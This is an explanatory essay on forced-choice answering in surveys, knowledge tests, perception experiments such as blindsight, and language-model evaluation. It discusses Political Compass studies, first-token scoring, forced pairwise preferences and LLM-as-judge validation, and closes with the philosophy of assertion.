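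The evidence that forced answering increases dishonesty is weaker. *Getting to the Bottom of Response Behavior When Using Forced Answering*, a set of slides on this experiment by Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2017), lists increased faking as an effect of forced answering but reports a correlation of 0.00 between the two. The claim depends on an indirect path, in which forced answering slightly increased annoyance and annoyed people more often reported faking. But the slides' table also gives a correlation of 0.00 between annoyance and faking, so the support for this path is doubtful.

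Other studies found no effect of forced answering on dropout. Décieux and colleagues point out that several of these used members of survey panels, who earn points or other rewards for finishing. Whether people leave a survey that doesn't allow skipping questions probably depends on how personal the questions are and what they lose by leaving.

### Removing the option, the skip and the exit

A survey can restrict people in three separate ways, and each restriction leaves them with different choices.

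- **No "don't know" option.** People can still leave the question blank if the survey permits it, but Elkjær and Wlezien's respondents almost never did.
- **No skipping.** People have to respond before they can continue. They can still decline to answer if "prefer not to answer" is on the list.
- **No way to leave.** People have to finish. The web experiments did not impose this restriction, and Sischka and colleagues even provided a button for leaving.

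When reluctant respondents leave a survey, the researcher loses data but also collects fewer forced answers. The remaining answers come from people who were more willing to give them, so each may be more sincere, but the sample represents the population less well.

A language model that fills in the ticket form under constrained decoding can't abstain in any of these ways. If the schema is only given in the prompt, the model can still break the format, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Usman's experiment. Breaking the format is more like leaving the survey than answering "don't know", because the company loses the whole form rather than one field. Reactance is a theory about people, so we can't use the dropout figures to estimate how often a model would break the format.

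Survey designers can also let people leave a question blank but politely ask them once to reconsider, which is milder than blocking the skip. In a study by Edith de Leeuw and colleagues, cited by Décieux and colleagues, the polite request produced the highest response rates, while an explicit "prefer not to answer" option increased missing data and often made the answers less reliable. The request may recover answers from people who were satisficing while still letting people with no opinion decline again.

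### How to report a forced opinion

In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, most people who had to choose between keeping and eliminating the estate tax chose to eliminate it. When people could answer "don't know," that was the most common answer. A newspaper could accurately report the result of the forced choice, but it could not infer that most Americans want to eliminate the tax, because many respondents did not have that opinion.

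Forced answers often show reasonably well which way a population leans. Offering "don't know" on border security, for example, shifted the balance between the two sides by less than 1 point. Pollsters should still publish the exact question and say whether people could answer "don't know" or skip it. Comparisons between well-informed and poorly informed groups need more caution, because leaving out "don't know" can create or conceal a difference between them.

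A split-ballot experiment can estimate how many people would have said "don't know" in the group that wasn't offered that option, but it can't identify them. If someone in that group chooses "eliminate", researchers can't tell from the answer whether the person had an opinion, inferred one from the wording or guessed.

A company could use the same method on its support tickets by adding `unknown` to the form for a random half of them. If the model entered `unknown` on 30% of those tickets, it would probably have done so on about 30% of the others, which means about that share of the others' sentiment labels were forced. The company still wouldn't know which ones, and the estimate would be too low or too high if the model used `unknown` too rarely or too often.

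## Forced guesses in knowledge tests and perception experiments

Unlike opinion questions, knowledge tests and perception experiments have correct answers, so researchers can check whether forced answers are any better than noise. Researchers in both fields sometimes force people to answer because people differ in how readily they say "don't know".

Suppose Ana and Ben take a test of 20 questions with four options each. Both know ten of the answers and can rule out two options on each of the other ten questions. Ana says "don't know" unless she is certain, while Ben always picks an option. Ana scores 10 and Ben scores about 15, although they know the same things. If the test requires them to pick an option for every question, both score about 15.

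Now suppose Ana and Ben had no idea about the other ten questions. Lucky guesses would bring Ben's score to about 12.5, while Ana would still score 10. Forcing Ana to answer would again even out their scores, but this time her "don't know" answers weren't hiding any knowledge. Political scientists disagree about which case is more common.

### What "don't know" hides in surveys of political knowledge

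*Developing valid knowledge scales* (Mondak, 2001) compares ways of handling "don't know" answers, using a pilot for the National Election Studies (a long-running American survey) and a separate survey around Tallahassee, Florida. According to *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (Sturgis, Allum and Smith, 2008), Mondak and colleagues argue that personality affects how willing people are to guess, so a survey that offers "don't know" would underestimate what the public knows and distort comparisons between groups. Mondak recommends multiple-choice questions that don't explicitly offer "don't know", as is common in educational testing.

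Men consistently score higher than women on political knowledge, and *Using surveys to assess students' political knowledge* considers whether part of the gap comes from how they respond to the questions. A PoliticsHome column says that men tend to answer when they are less certain and sometimes just guess. It describes an experiment that could measure willingness to answer separately from knowledge, because every answer except "don't know" was false. One question asked who gave Churchill's speech about fighting on the beaches, and offered John Lennon, Boudica, the cartoon character Rastamouse and "don't know".

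Sturgis, Allum and Smith tested for hidden knowledge by asking people who had answered "don't know" for their best guess. The guesses were statistically no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the large amount of hidden knowledge that Mondak's argument requires, though it doesn't rule out a small amount.

Robert Luskin and John Bullock (2011) tested whether discouraging "don't know" answers raised scores in two national survey experiments. *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011), a blog post about their paper, quotes their conclusion that it did, but "only slightly so" on open-ended questions and "spuriously so" on closed-ended ones. A blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time on a closed-ended question with four options, but almost never on an open-ended question, where people have to supply their own answer. *A Measurement Gap* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) reports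 that 60.7% of answers to the closed-ended questions were correct in the version that discouraged "don't know", but that a correction for guessing reduced this to 47.1%. By that estimate, about 22% of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

Most of the later evidence supports Luskin and Bullock. Jessee (2015), in *“Don’t Know” Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, used a statistical model of response patterns and also disputed the claim that "don't know" conceals much knowledge. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* draws on several studies to estimate that roughly 3% of people who know a fact still choose "don't know" on a closed-ended question. By contrast, Miller and Orr (2008), in *Experimenting with a ‘Third Way’ in Political Knowledge Estimation*, found that removing the "don't know" option produced higher estimates of knowledge. But lucky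 guesses would also raise the estimates, so the extra correct answers may not reflect knowledge.

How much knowledge people hide behind "don't know" may depend on how much they fear being wrong. In *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, Brown and Pope (2021) replicated Luskin and Bullock's result on two online survey platforms but not on Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Workers there did hide knowledge. Brown and Pope attribute this to the workers' experience with attention checks and other quality controls, which teach them to avoid errors.

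Language models' abstentions can also conceal knowledge. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, models beat chance on logic problems they had first answered with "Unknown".

Even if people who say "don't know" have no hidden knowledge, people who guess have an advantage over them, because some guesses are right. That is a reason to make everyone answer, or to correct the scores. But removing "don't know" also removes a sign of how confident the other respondents are. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) examined 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share of people who said "don't know" explained about half the variation in average confidence among those who answered.

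### Correcting for lucky guesses

The simplest correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly. Let *c* be the share who know it and *k* the number of options. If everyone has to answer, then

$$
\text{accuracy} = c + \frac{1-c}{k}
\qquad \text{so} \qquad
c = \frac{k \times \text{accuracy} - 1}{k-1}
$$

With four options and 40% correct answers, *c* is (4 × 0.40 − 1)/3 = 0.20. This means that 20 people in 100 know the answer and the other 80 guess, 20 of them correctly.

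When people can abstain, a researcher can estimate the number of lucky guesses from the number of wrong answers. With *k* options, blind guessers average *k* − 1 wrong answers for every right one, so the correction subtracts 1/(*k* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer. Some exams use this correction as a penalty. With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, so a blind guess earns nothing on average. If Ana and Ben can rule out two options, the penalty still doesn't make their scores equal. Each of Ben's guesses then earns ½ − ½ × ⅓ = ⅓ of a point on average, so he scores about 13.3 and she scores 10.

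The correction can be badly wrong when people aren't guessing blindly. In each of these invented groups of 100 people, 40 choose the right answer from four options, so the formula estimates that 20 know it.

| The group | Correct answers | People who know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 know, and 80 guess blindly | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 |
| 40 know, and 60 confidently believe a wrong answer | 40 + 0 = 40 | 40 |
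| 60 can rule out two options, and 40 guess blindly | 30 + 10 = 40 | 0 |

Adding options reduces the effect of luck, but *Response options and the measurement of political knowledge* notes that more numerous or more plausible options also give people more to consider, which may lead some to satisfice.

Guesses can also be biased. Shen and colleagues asked 1,253 Mechanical Turk workers nine factual questions on politically charged subjects, such as whether global warming is happening and where Barack Obama was born. In the version without a "don't know" option, supporters of a party were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their party. The gap was 21 points in a version that included the option and an introduction discouraging guessing.

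Shen and colleagues changed several features at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the option. The second version also left out statements about what some people believe, though removing those alone did not narrow the gap. In their regression results, correct answers that suited a person's party fell by about 17 points between the two versions, while correct answers that didn't suit it stayed the same. Blind guessing would have inflated both kinds in the first version, so both should have fallen in the second. People who didn't know seem to have mostly picked the answer their party would like. Some of the lost correct answers may have reflected real knowledge, given what Brown and Pope found about Mechanical Turk, but hidden knowledge alone wouldn't explain why only the answers that suited a person's party fell.

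Suppose 30% of a party's supporters know the answer to a question with two options, and seven in ten of the rest choose the answer that suits the party. If that answer is correct, 79% get the question right and the correction formula estimates that 58% know it. If the other answer is correct, 51% get it right and the estimate is 2%. The errors cancel in an average over equal numbers of both kinds of question, but any comparison between the two kinds is wrong.

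News polls are especially prone to this problem. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% offered an explicit "don't know" or "not sure", and about half of the questions had only two options.

### Two-alternative forced choice

Differences in people's caution also complicate perception experiments. Suppose an experimenter shows a faint flash on some trials and nothing on others, and asks each time whether there was a flash. A person who says "yes" less often than another might have worse eyesight, or might want more evidence before saying "yes".

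Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, the theory treats the evidence a person receives as a quantity that varies randomly from trial to trial and tends to be higher when there is a flash. The person says "yes" when the evidence exceeds some level, called the criterion. In the simplest version, the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread whether or not there is a flash. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

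$$
d' = z(H) - z(F)
$$

*H* is the share of flashes that the person answers "yes" to, and *F* is the share of empty trials that they answer "yes" to. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

In two-alternative forced choice, every trial contains a flash, and the person has to say which of two places or two moments it was in. "I saw nothing" is not an available answer. The person no longer needs a criterion for saying "yes", because they can compare the evidence from the two alternatives and choose the stronger. The difference between the two pieces of evidence averages *d′*. Its variance is the sum of two variances of 1, so its standard deviation is √2. The person is right whenever the difference is positive, which happens with a probability equal to the share of a normal curve below *d′*/√2. Rearranging gives

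$$
d' = \sqrt{2} \times z(\text{proportion correct})
$$

If someone is right 76% of the time, *z*(0.76) is about 0.71 and *d′* is about 1.0. At 50% correct, *d′* is 0. The formula assumes the person has no preference for either alternative. Someone who tends to choose the left side regardless of the evidence will score lower than their sensitivity allows, so experimenters place the flash on each side equally often and check for such a preference.

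The table shows two imaginary people with the same sensitivity and different criteria.

| Measure | Lenient person | Cautious person |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" when there is a flash | 69.1% | 15.9% |
| Says "yes" when there is no flash | 30.9% | 2.3% |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct in two-alternative forced choice | 76% | 76% |

The cautious person denies seeing about five flashes in six but can still choose the right place three times in four. Their forced answers show that they are more sensitive to the flashes than their denials suggest, just as Ana's forced answers revealed partial knowledge when she had it.

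### Blindsight and the cautious observer

The best-known forced guesses in perception research come from people who are blind in part of their visual field because of damage to the primary visual cortex, the part of the brain that first processes signals from the eyes. In 1974, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues reported experiments with one such patient, D.B., who denied seeing what they showed him in the blind area.

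*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes experiments with a patient known as D.B. Researchers first flashed a light and asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements corresponded only weakly to the light's position. When he reached for the target with a finger instead, the correspondence was very clear, especially for larger targets. He could also distinguish an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, at rates well above chance, and he did better with larger figures. Researchers call this ability blindsight.

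Someone could object that D.B. was only cautious. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* defines blindsight by above-chance performance on forced-choice tasks without awareness, and notes that researchers usually measure awareness with yes/no questions. Unlike a forced choice, a yes/no answer depends on the person's criterion for saying "yes". The cautious person in the table, who has ordinary but weak vision and is reluctant to say "yes", would therefore appear to have mild blindsight.

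Researchers can test this by measuring *d′* in both tasks. If caution is the whole explanation, the two values should match after correcting for the √2, as they do in the table. According to *The nature of blindsight*, a review of the field, patients are more sensitive in forced choice than in yes/no tasks even after such corrections. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same in two macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. The monkeys responded with eye movements to identical targets in both tasks, and their sensitivity was significantly higher in forced choice. The difference did not appear for faint targets shown on the undamaged side. A cautious criterion therefore explains at most part of the gap between what patients report and what they can do.

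This still leaves open whether the patients see nothing at all. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing*, reproduced the usual blindsight results with patient GR, but a third experiment suggested that her performance did not come from unconscious vision. They considered whether she had very poor conscious vision instead. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, found that the conclusion depended on how they had another patient, SL, report her experience. A patient who can only answer yes or no about awareness faces a second forced choice, and may report a faint impression as a "no".

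One experiment with the patient G.Y. suggests that he couldn't deliberately use the information in his guesses. *The nature of blindsight* describes a task in which he had to give the opposite of what he was shown, for example "right" for an arrow pointing left. He succeeded at the ordinary version without awareness, but performed at chance on the reversed one. If he had been able to treat his inclination to say "left" as evidence about the arrow, he could have answered "right".

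### Reliable guesses and single answers

Suppose a patient has to choose between X and O on each of 100 trials. The patient says every time that they saw nothing and are only guessing, but 76 of the answers are correct. Random guessing would produce a score that high in fewer than one in a million such experiments, so the answers carry information about the figures. The experimenter can use these forced answers as evidence, like thermometer readings, even though the patient doesn't claim to know which figure was shown.

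The patient's success rate describes the whole series of trials. On any one trial, the patient says "X" because the rules require an X or an O, and says it the same way whether or not the figure was an X. The patient is usually right, so the experimenter has reason to expect an X, but that doesn't make the patient's answer a claim that there was one. If the experimenter later shows the patient the results, the patient might say, "It was probably an X, because I'm usually right about these." That would be a claim, based on the record of earlier trials.

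The company with the support tickets could run a similar experiment by taking tickets whose transcripts show how the customer felt, hiding the transcripts from the model and having it fill in the form from the remaining details. If 60% of those customers were unhappy, a model that always entered `negative` would be right 60% of the time without using anything in the tickets, so the baseline would be 60% rather than one in three. If the model got 70% right, its labels would reflect some information from details such as priority and repeated contact. The company could then reasonably use the labels to decide whom to phone first, while recording that they are predictions made without a transcript.

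## Forced choice in measuring model opinions and in rating text

Researchers who want to know a language model's political views often give it a questionnaire written for people. They can't mark its answers right or wrong, but they can test whether the model gives the same answer when they change how they ask.

### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". For each one, the respondent chooses "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two scores between −10 and 10, one for economic views (left to right) and one for social views (libertarian to authoritarian).

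*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four answers. One defended this as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases".

Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of this pressure by first giving ten models the propositions and the four options without telling them to choose one. They then added forcing prompts of increasing strength. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label, and the next added that it had to pick one of the four options. A stronger version added "or I will lose my job", and the strongest also warned that the user's grandmother would otherwise die. The table shows some of the results.

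| Model | Valid answers without forcing | Effect of the forcing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid with every prompt |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions, but not with threats |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5% | Complied with plain instructions, but not with threats |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | At most 1 answer in 62 | At least 80.6% valid |
| GPT-4 (two versions) | None | Few or no valid answers |

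An answer counted as invalid if it was neutral or expressed a view outside the four options. In 95 of 100 sampled invalid answers, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, typically with a phrase like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". It argued for both sides in 63 of the answers, argued for one side in 22, and refused in only 6.

One argument for forcing an answer anyway is that AI companies train some models not to express opinions on sensitive issues, so the disclaimer might hide a real leaning, just as Mondak believed that "don't know" hides real knowledge. Röttger and colleagues reply that researchers can't justify conclusions about a model from a side it takes only under pressure. If forcing does uncover a settled opinion, it should at least stay the same when the wording of the question changes slightly.

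Models' forced answers often changed with the wording of the prompt. Röttger and colleagues tested the two models that gave the most valid answers when forced to choose, Mistral 7B v0.1 and GPT-3.5, by introducing the propositions in ten slightly different ways. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". It switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14.

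The overall scores were more stable than the individual answers. Both models stayed on the libertarian left in all ten versions, though each model's two most distant scores were about 3 points apart. That is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test in 2020, partly because the test places those two candidates close together.

Röttger and colleagues also removed the list of options and asked both models to write something, such as a blog post, about each proposition. They still told the models to agree or disagree clearly. The majority position changed on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, always from agreement to disagreement.

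Röttger and colleagues report that the changes mostly moved the models to the right on economic questions and in a libertarian direction on social ones. But a real change in political outlook would probably have produced some changes from disagreement to agreement too. The models may instead have been more likely to agree when choosing from a list, or more likely to disagree when writing at length. The political direction of the changes would then depend on the wording of the test's propositions. One of the 12 studies in the review, by Jochen Hartmann and colleagues, fits this explanation. When they negated the propositions, GPT-3.5 stayed on the libertarian left but appeared much closer to the centre.

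### Newer models and other questionnaires

Röttger and colleagues ran their experiments in January 2024, so their rates of invalid answers may not apply to current models. The general leaning toward the libertarian left has persisted. David Rozado found it in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), where models averaged −3.7 on the economic scale and −4.2 on the social scale. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) still places most of the larger instruction-tuned models on the libertarian left when they answer multiple-choice questions without being assigned a political role.

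That study averages the answers over 300 test configurations and permutes the format, so a model that ignores the propositions and follows a habit, such as always choosing the first option, should end up near the centre. A score near the centre may therefore mean only that the test picked up little political signal, not that the model is moderate. The study limits its conclusion to a tendency among models that respond reliably to the propositions.

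*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the test and cites Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. Those questionnaires also offer fixed answers, which weakens the finding as support, because that format could itself produce the shared lean. The study does limit its claims to positions on the test and excludes unconstrained political reasoning.

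Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, investigated what changes a model's score. They gave the test to four small open-weight models, using Röttger and colleagues' ten prompts and several decoding settings. The wording of the prompt strongly affected scores, while settings such as temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, had little effect.

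They then further trained copies of each model on eight datasets, four political and four neutral. This often changed the scores, and neutral text changed them about as often as political text did. Llama 3's social score, for example, changed significantly after training on all four neutral datasets and on three of the four political ones. Four datasets of each kind are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two. But there is no obvious reason for neutral text to change a political opinion, so the training may instead have changed how the models respond to questionnaires.

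Kamal and colleagues say that people, unlike the models, do not change their answers when the framing of a question changes. That is too strong, because Converse's respondents often changed sides even when the question stayed the same. Röttger and colleagues make the more defensible claim that wording affects people somewhat and models much more.

Models' answers to surveys of cultural values are also unstable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale. They reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the option's text. Neither change affects what a question means, but every model's answers shifted significantly, often by more than the standard deviation between countries.

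The differences between countries are small, so a change in a model's answer can easily exceed them. On Khan and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring options are a third of a point apart, while the standard deviation between countries is 0.114. A country's figure combines many people's answers, so it can differ from another's by a fraction of a step, whereas a model that switches to another option moves at least one whole step. But a study of which country a model most resembles relies on these small differences, so its result could depend on whether 1 stood for "very important" or "not at all important".

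### First-token scoring

Instead of letting the model write an answer, some studies of model opinions use first-token scoring, which applies label scoring to the letters of a multiple-choice question. The method produces a choice even when the model would almost certainly have begun its answer with "Sure" or "I'm sorry".

The method made more sense for older models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that models that weren't trained to follow instructions often produced text that researchers couldn't interpret as an answer, so researchers ranked the probabilities of the options instead.

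Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared models' first-token choices with their written answers on 414 survey questions about public issues. They shuffled the options ten times and used a trained classifier to match each written answer to an option. The first-token choice differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Much of the gap came from refusals, since the smallest model refused about half of the questions when it could write its answer. A considerable gap remained even without the refusals.

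First-token scores were also easy to influence by accident. When the prompt included a sample question that ended with "Answer: C", the method recorded C as the largest Llama 2 model's opinion about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt just told the model to start with a single letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with correct answers, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on its first-token answers. *Look at the Text* also found that written answers generally scored higher on this test. Opinions have no correct answers to check against, but users see the written answer. Written answers were also more consistent across the shuffled orders for five of Wang and colleagues' six models.

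All of these results come from 2024. The gap narrowed as models grew, so it may be small for current models that follow a request for a single letter. The method also has a weakness with models that reason before they answer, because reading the letter probabilities straight after the question measures the model before it has reasoned.

### Forced choices between two outcomes

Researchers can also ask a model to choose between two outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used such choices in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and argued that a model's consistent choices are evidence of a coherent system of values.

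Consistency includes transitivity, which means that a model that chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. Any three outcomes allow eight combinations of pairwise choices, two of which are circular, so random choices would be circular a quarter of the time. If a model's choices are almost never circular, they follow some ranking. A researcher can then give each outcome a number, called its utility, that predicts which of two outcomes the model will choose.

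But a ranking does not have to reflect values. A model that always picked the country that comes first in the alphabet would be perfectly transitive. The ranking can also be very weak. Suppose a model free to answer in its own words would say 90% of the time that lives in all countries count equally. For each pair, 6% of its answers would name the higher-ranked country and 4% the lower-ranked one, with the same ranking across all pairs.

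Suppose a model is asked to choose between two countries and gives 90% probability to answering that they are equal, 6% to one country and 4% to the other. If the researcher accepts only the name of a country and records the more probable one, this model's choices will look identical to those of a model that gives its favourite 95%. Sampling would distinguish the two models, but it would not show the 90% given to equality, because rescaling turns 6% and 4% into 60% and 40%.

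Consistent forced choices don't show that a model would express the same preference if it could abstain. Khan and colleagues tested this by adding an option for indifference between the alternatives. They report that the high-level findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate.

This result doesn't prove that the preferences were absent. The models in Ling and colleagues' study chose "Unknown" on many logic problems they could have solved, so a model that does lean one way might also choose an option for indifference. A forced ranking could still help predict what a model will do when software forces a similar choice, for example between two job applications. It is much weaker evidence of what the model will say in a conversation, where it can answer that the lives count equally.

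### Texts with more than one reasonable rating

Many companies use a language model to rate texts for properties such as toxicity or helpfulness. None of the available labels fits the ticket with no transcript, but more than one label can also fit the same text. "Nice work, genius" is an insult if the writer is being sarcastic and a compliment otherwise. A rater who sees only those words might find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable.

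*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two reasons an item can have more than one reasonable label. A task is ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to tell what someone meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Adding context and tightening definitions can help, but some raters will still find several labels reasonable.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a rater has to pick only one label in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out the mathematics. A rater's response set contains every label the rater finds reasonable. The forced-choice transition matrix gives the probability that a rater with a given response set will pick each label when only one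 is allowed.

Suppose the question is whether a comment is toxic, and the only answers are Yes and No. Let *s*<sub>Y</sub> be the share of raters who find only Yes reasonable, *s*<sub>N</sub> the share who find only No reasonable, and *s*<sub>YN</sub> the share who find both reasonable. Let *a* be the probability that a rater in the last group picks Yes. If nobody makes careless mistakes, the forced ratings are

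$$
\begin{pmatrix} \text{share picking Yes} \\ \text{share picking No} \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & a \\ 0 & 1 & 1-a \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} s_Y \\ s_N \\ s_{YN} \end{pmatrix}
$$

The 2 × 3 matrix is the transition matrix. Its third column describes what raters do when both labels seem reasonable. The top row of the product gives the share who pick Yes, which is *s*<sub>Y</sub> + *a* × *s*<sub>YN</sub>. The table applies this formula to three invented comments.

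| | Comment A | Comment B | Comment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Yes is reasonable | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Only No is reasonable | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Both are reasonable | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of picking Yes when both are reasonable | not applicable | 50% | 0% |
| **Forced ratings of Yes** | **40%** | **40%** | **40%** |
| Raters who find Yes reasonable | 40% | 70% | 100% |

The forced ratings are the same for all three comments, but the raters' views of them are very different. If a website removes any comment that more than half of raters could reasonably call toxic, it should keep comment A and remove B and C, but it can't use the forced ratings to tell A from the other two.

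Guerdan and colleagues prove that in a task like this, forced ratings alone cannot recover the response sets, even if raters make no mistakes. More raters would only make the 40% more precise. The response sets become recoverable if raters can also choose "Maybe" and are instructed to do so whenever both answers seem reasonable, because each response set then has its own answer.

### Choosing an automated judge by agreement

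Before a company relies on an automated judge, it usually compares the judge's ratings with human ones. Several people rate each text, and the company treats the most common rating as correct and selects the model that agrees with those ratings most often. The company can end up selecting the wrong model if people and models differ in how they choose between two reasonable labels.

Every human rater considers Yes a reasonable answer for comment C, but most rate it as not toxic because they answer No when in doubt. Suppose one model, run repeatedly, has the same response sets as the raters but answers Yes when in doubt. It always rates the comment as toxic, so it disagrees with the majority. A second model's response set contains only Yes in 40% of runs and only No in the other 60%. Its most common rating is No, so it agrees with the majority. Selecting by agreement would favour the second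 model, even though its response sets are less like the raters'.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found such errors in practice. Judges selected by agreement with forced ratings performed as much as 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. In an example Luke Guerdan published with the project's code, the standard method ranked the best judge, o3-mini, fourth.

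The 31% is the largest loss reported, so a typical loss is smaller. The measure of success also depends on response sets, since it compares a judge's decisions with those based on every label people find reasonable. A company that only wants to predict which single label people will pick has less reason to change its method.

A case study in the earlier version shows how sensitive the ranking can be. It used online comments in which "Not toxic" and "Hard to say" shared one category. Nobody had collected response sets, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many of the raters who chose that category would also have accepted "Toxic" as reasonable. They then checked how often each judge agreed with the human raters about whether to remove a comment.

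If none of those people would have accepted "Toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human decisions on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% would have, the figures were 42% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% for Mistral Small. Choosing the model that agreed most with the most common forced rating led to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both cases.

Mistral Small probably rated nearly every comment as toxic, which would explain how changing the assumption could take it from almost no matches to a perfect score. These figures therefore don't show that it was a good judge, but they do show that the choice of judge can depend on how many people found a second label reasonable, which the forced ratings had not recorded.

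### Collecting every reasonable label

Guerdan and colleagues' main remedy is to ask people and models to select every label they find reasonable. The company can then set its own threshold, such as removing a comment if more than half of the raters select "toxic". A forced rating leaves that decision to each rater, who may resolve doubtful cases differently from the company.

A company can do this without rating everything again. According to Guerdan's documentation for the code, about 100 items with both kinds of rating are enough to estimate the response sets behind an existing set of forced ratings reasonably well. A company that can't collect those ratings can try a range of assumptions, as in the case study, and see whether the same judge ranks first under all of them.

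The remedy may save raters some effort on a Yes/No question, because they no longer have to choose between two answers they find equally reasonable. With many options, it may take longer, since they have to consider each one. According to Guerdan's documentation, this trade-off needs more research.

Adding a clearly defined "Maybe" is simpler and can save money. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item on a form that distinguished all the response sets was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a form that did not. Careless mistakes by human raters often mattered less than how people and judges resolved doubtful cases. Such mistakes affect only the human ratings, so they tend to lower every judge's score and change the ranking less.

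On the ticket form, a developer could let the model enter a list of sentiment labels. It could then enter both `negative` and `mixed` for a call with an ambiguous summary. A list would not help with the untranscribed call, though. One rater might select all three labels because any could be true, while another might want to select none because the ticket supports none. Someone reading the database could not tell the first rater's answer from a report that the call itself was ambiguous, so the form would still need `unknown`.

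## Whether assertion requires the option of silence

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to assert something, and most of their examples involve speakers who could have kept quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, a survey of the main theories, asks whether an assertion has to be voluntary but doesn't answer the question.

Suppose Clara saw two cars collide and has to testify in court. A lawyer asks whether the traffic light was green. Clara didn't notice the light, but the judge will jail her unless she answers yes or no. She says "Yes". Her answer sounds like an assertion, but whether it is one depends on what a theory of assertion requires of the speaker.

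### Four accounts of assertion

Timothy Williamson defines assertion by the rule "One must: assert *p* only if one knows *p*", where *p* stands for any claim. An utterance is an assertion if the rule applies to it. Someone who breaks the rule has still asserted something, just as a footballer who commits a foul is still playing football.

The rule never requires anyone to speak, so people who don't know the answer can normally comply by staying silent or saying they don't know. Clara can do neither under the judge's order, so she breaks the rule whichever answer she gives. If she had seen the light, she could follow both the order and the rule by giving the answer she knew.

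Clara may therefore have made a faulty assertion with a good excuse. Williamson's theory allows for this, since a person who lies to save a life also breaks the rule and may be right to do so. The wording of the rule also leaves room for a critic to reply that a rule can't apply to someone who has no way of following it, in which case Clara has asserted nothing.

Other philosophers think assertion requires truth, justification or belief rather than knowledge. Clara has no idea what colour the light was, so she also breaks the justification and belief rules. She might satisfy the truth rule, but only by luck. Experiments by John Turri supported the knowledge rule, but later ones by Markus Kneer favoured the justification rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of Kneer's participants thought people could properly say something well supported that turned out to be false,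 but not something based on a hunch.

Other theories define assertion by the commitment a speaker takes on. Marsili observes in *The definition of assertion* that they differ on what being committed means. Charles Peirce held that asserting makes a person liable to penalties if the claim is false, unless there is "a definite and sufficient excuse". Robert Brandom holds that speakers must defend the claim against legitimate challenges and that they license hearers to draw conclusions from it. John MacFarlane adds that speakers can pass a challenge on to whoever told them the claim, and can escape the commitment only by withdrawing what they said.

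A court can penalize Clara whether or not she agreed to the penalty, so Peirce's liability doesn't depend on her freedom to stay silent. The judge's order might excuse her from the penalty, but she would need an excuse only if she had asserted something. For Brandom and MacFarlane, it matters more how she can respond when the lawyer asks, "How do you know?" If she can reply, "I don't, I had to pick one", she can withdraw the claim even though she couldn't refuse to answer.

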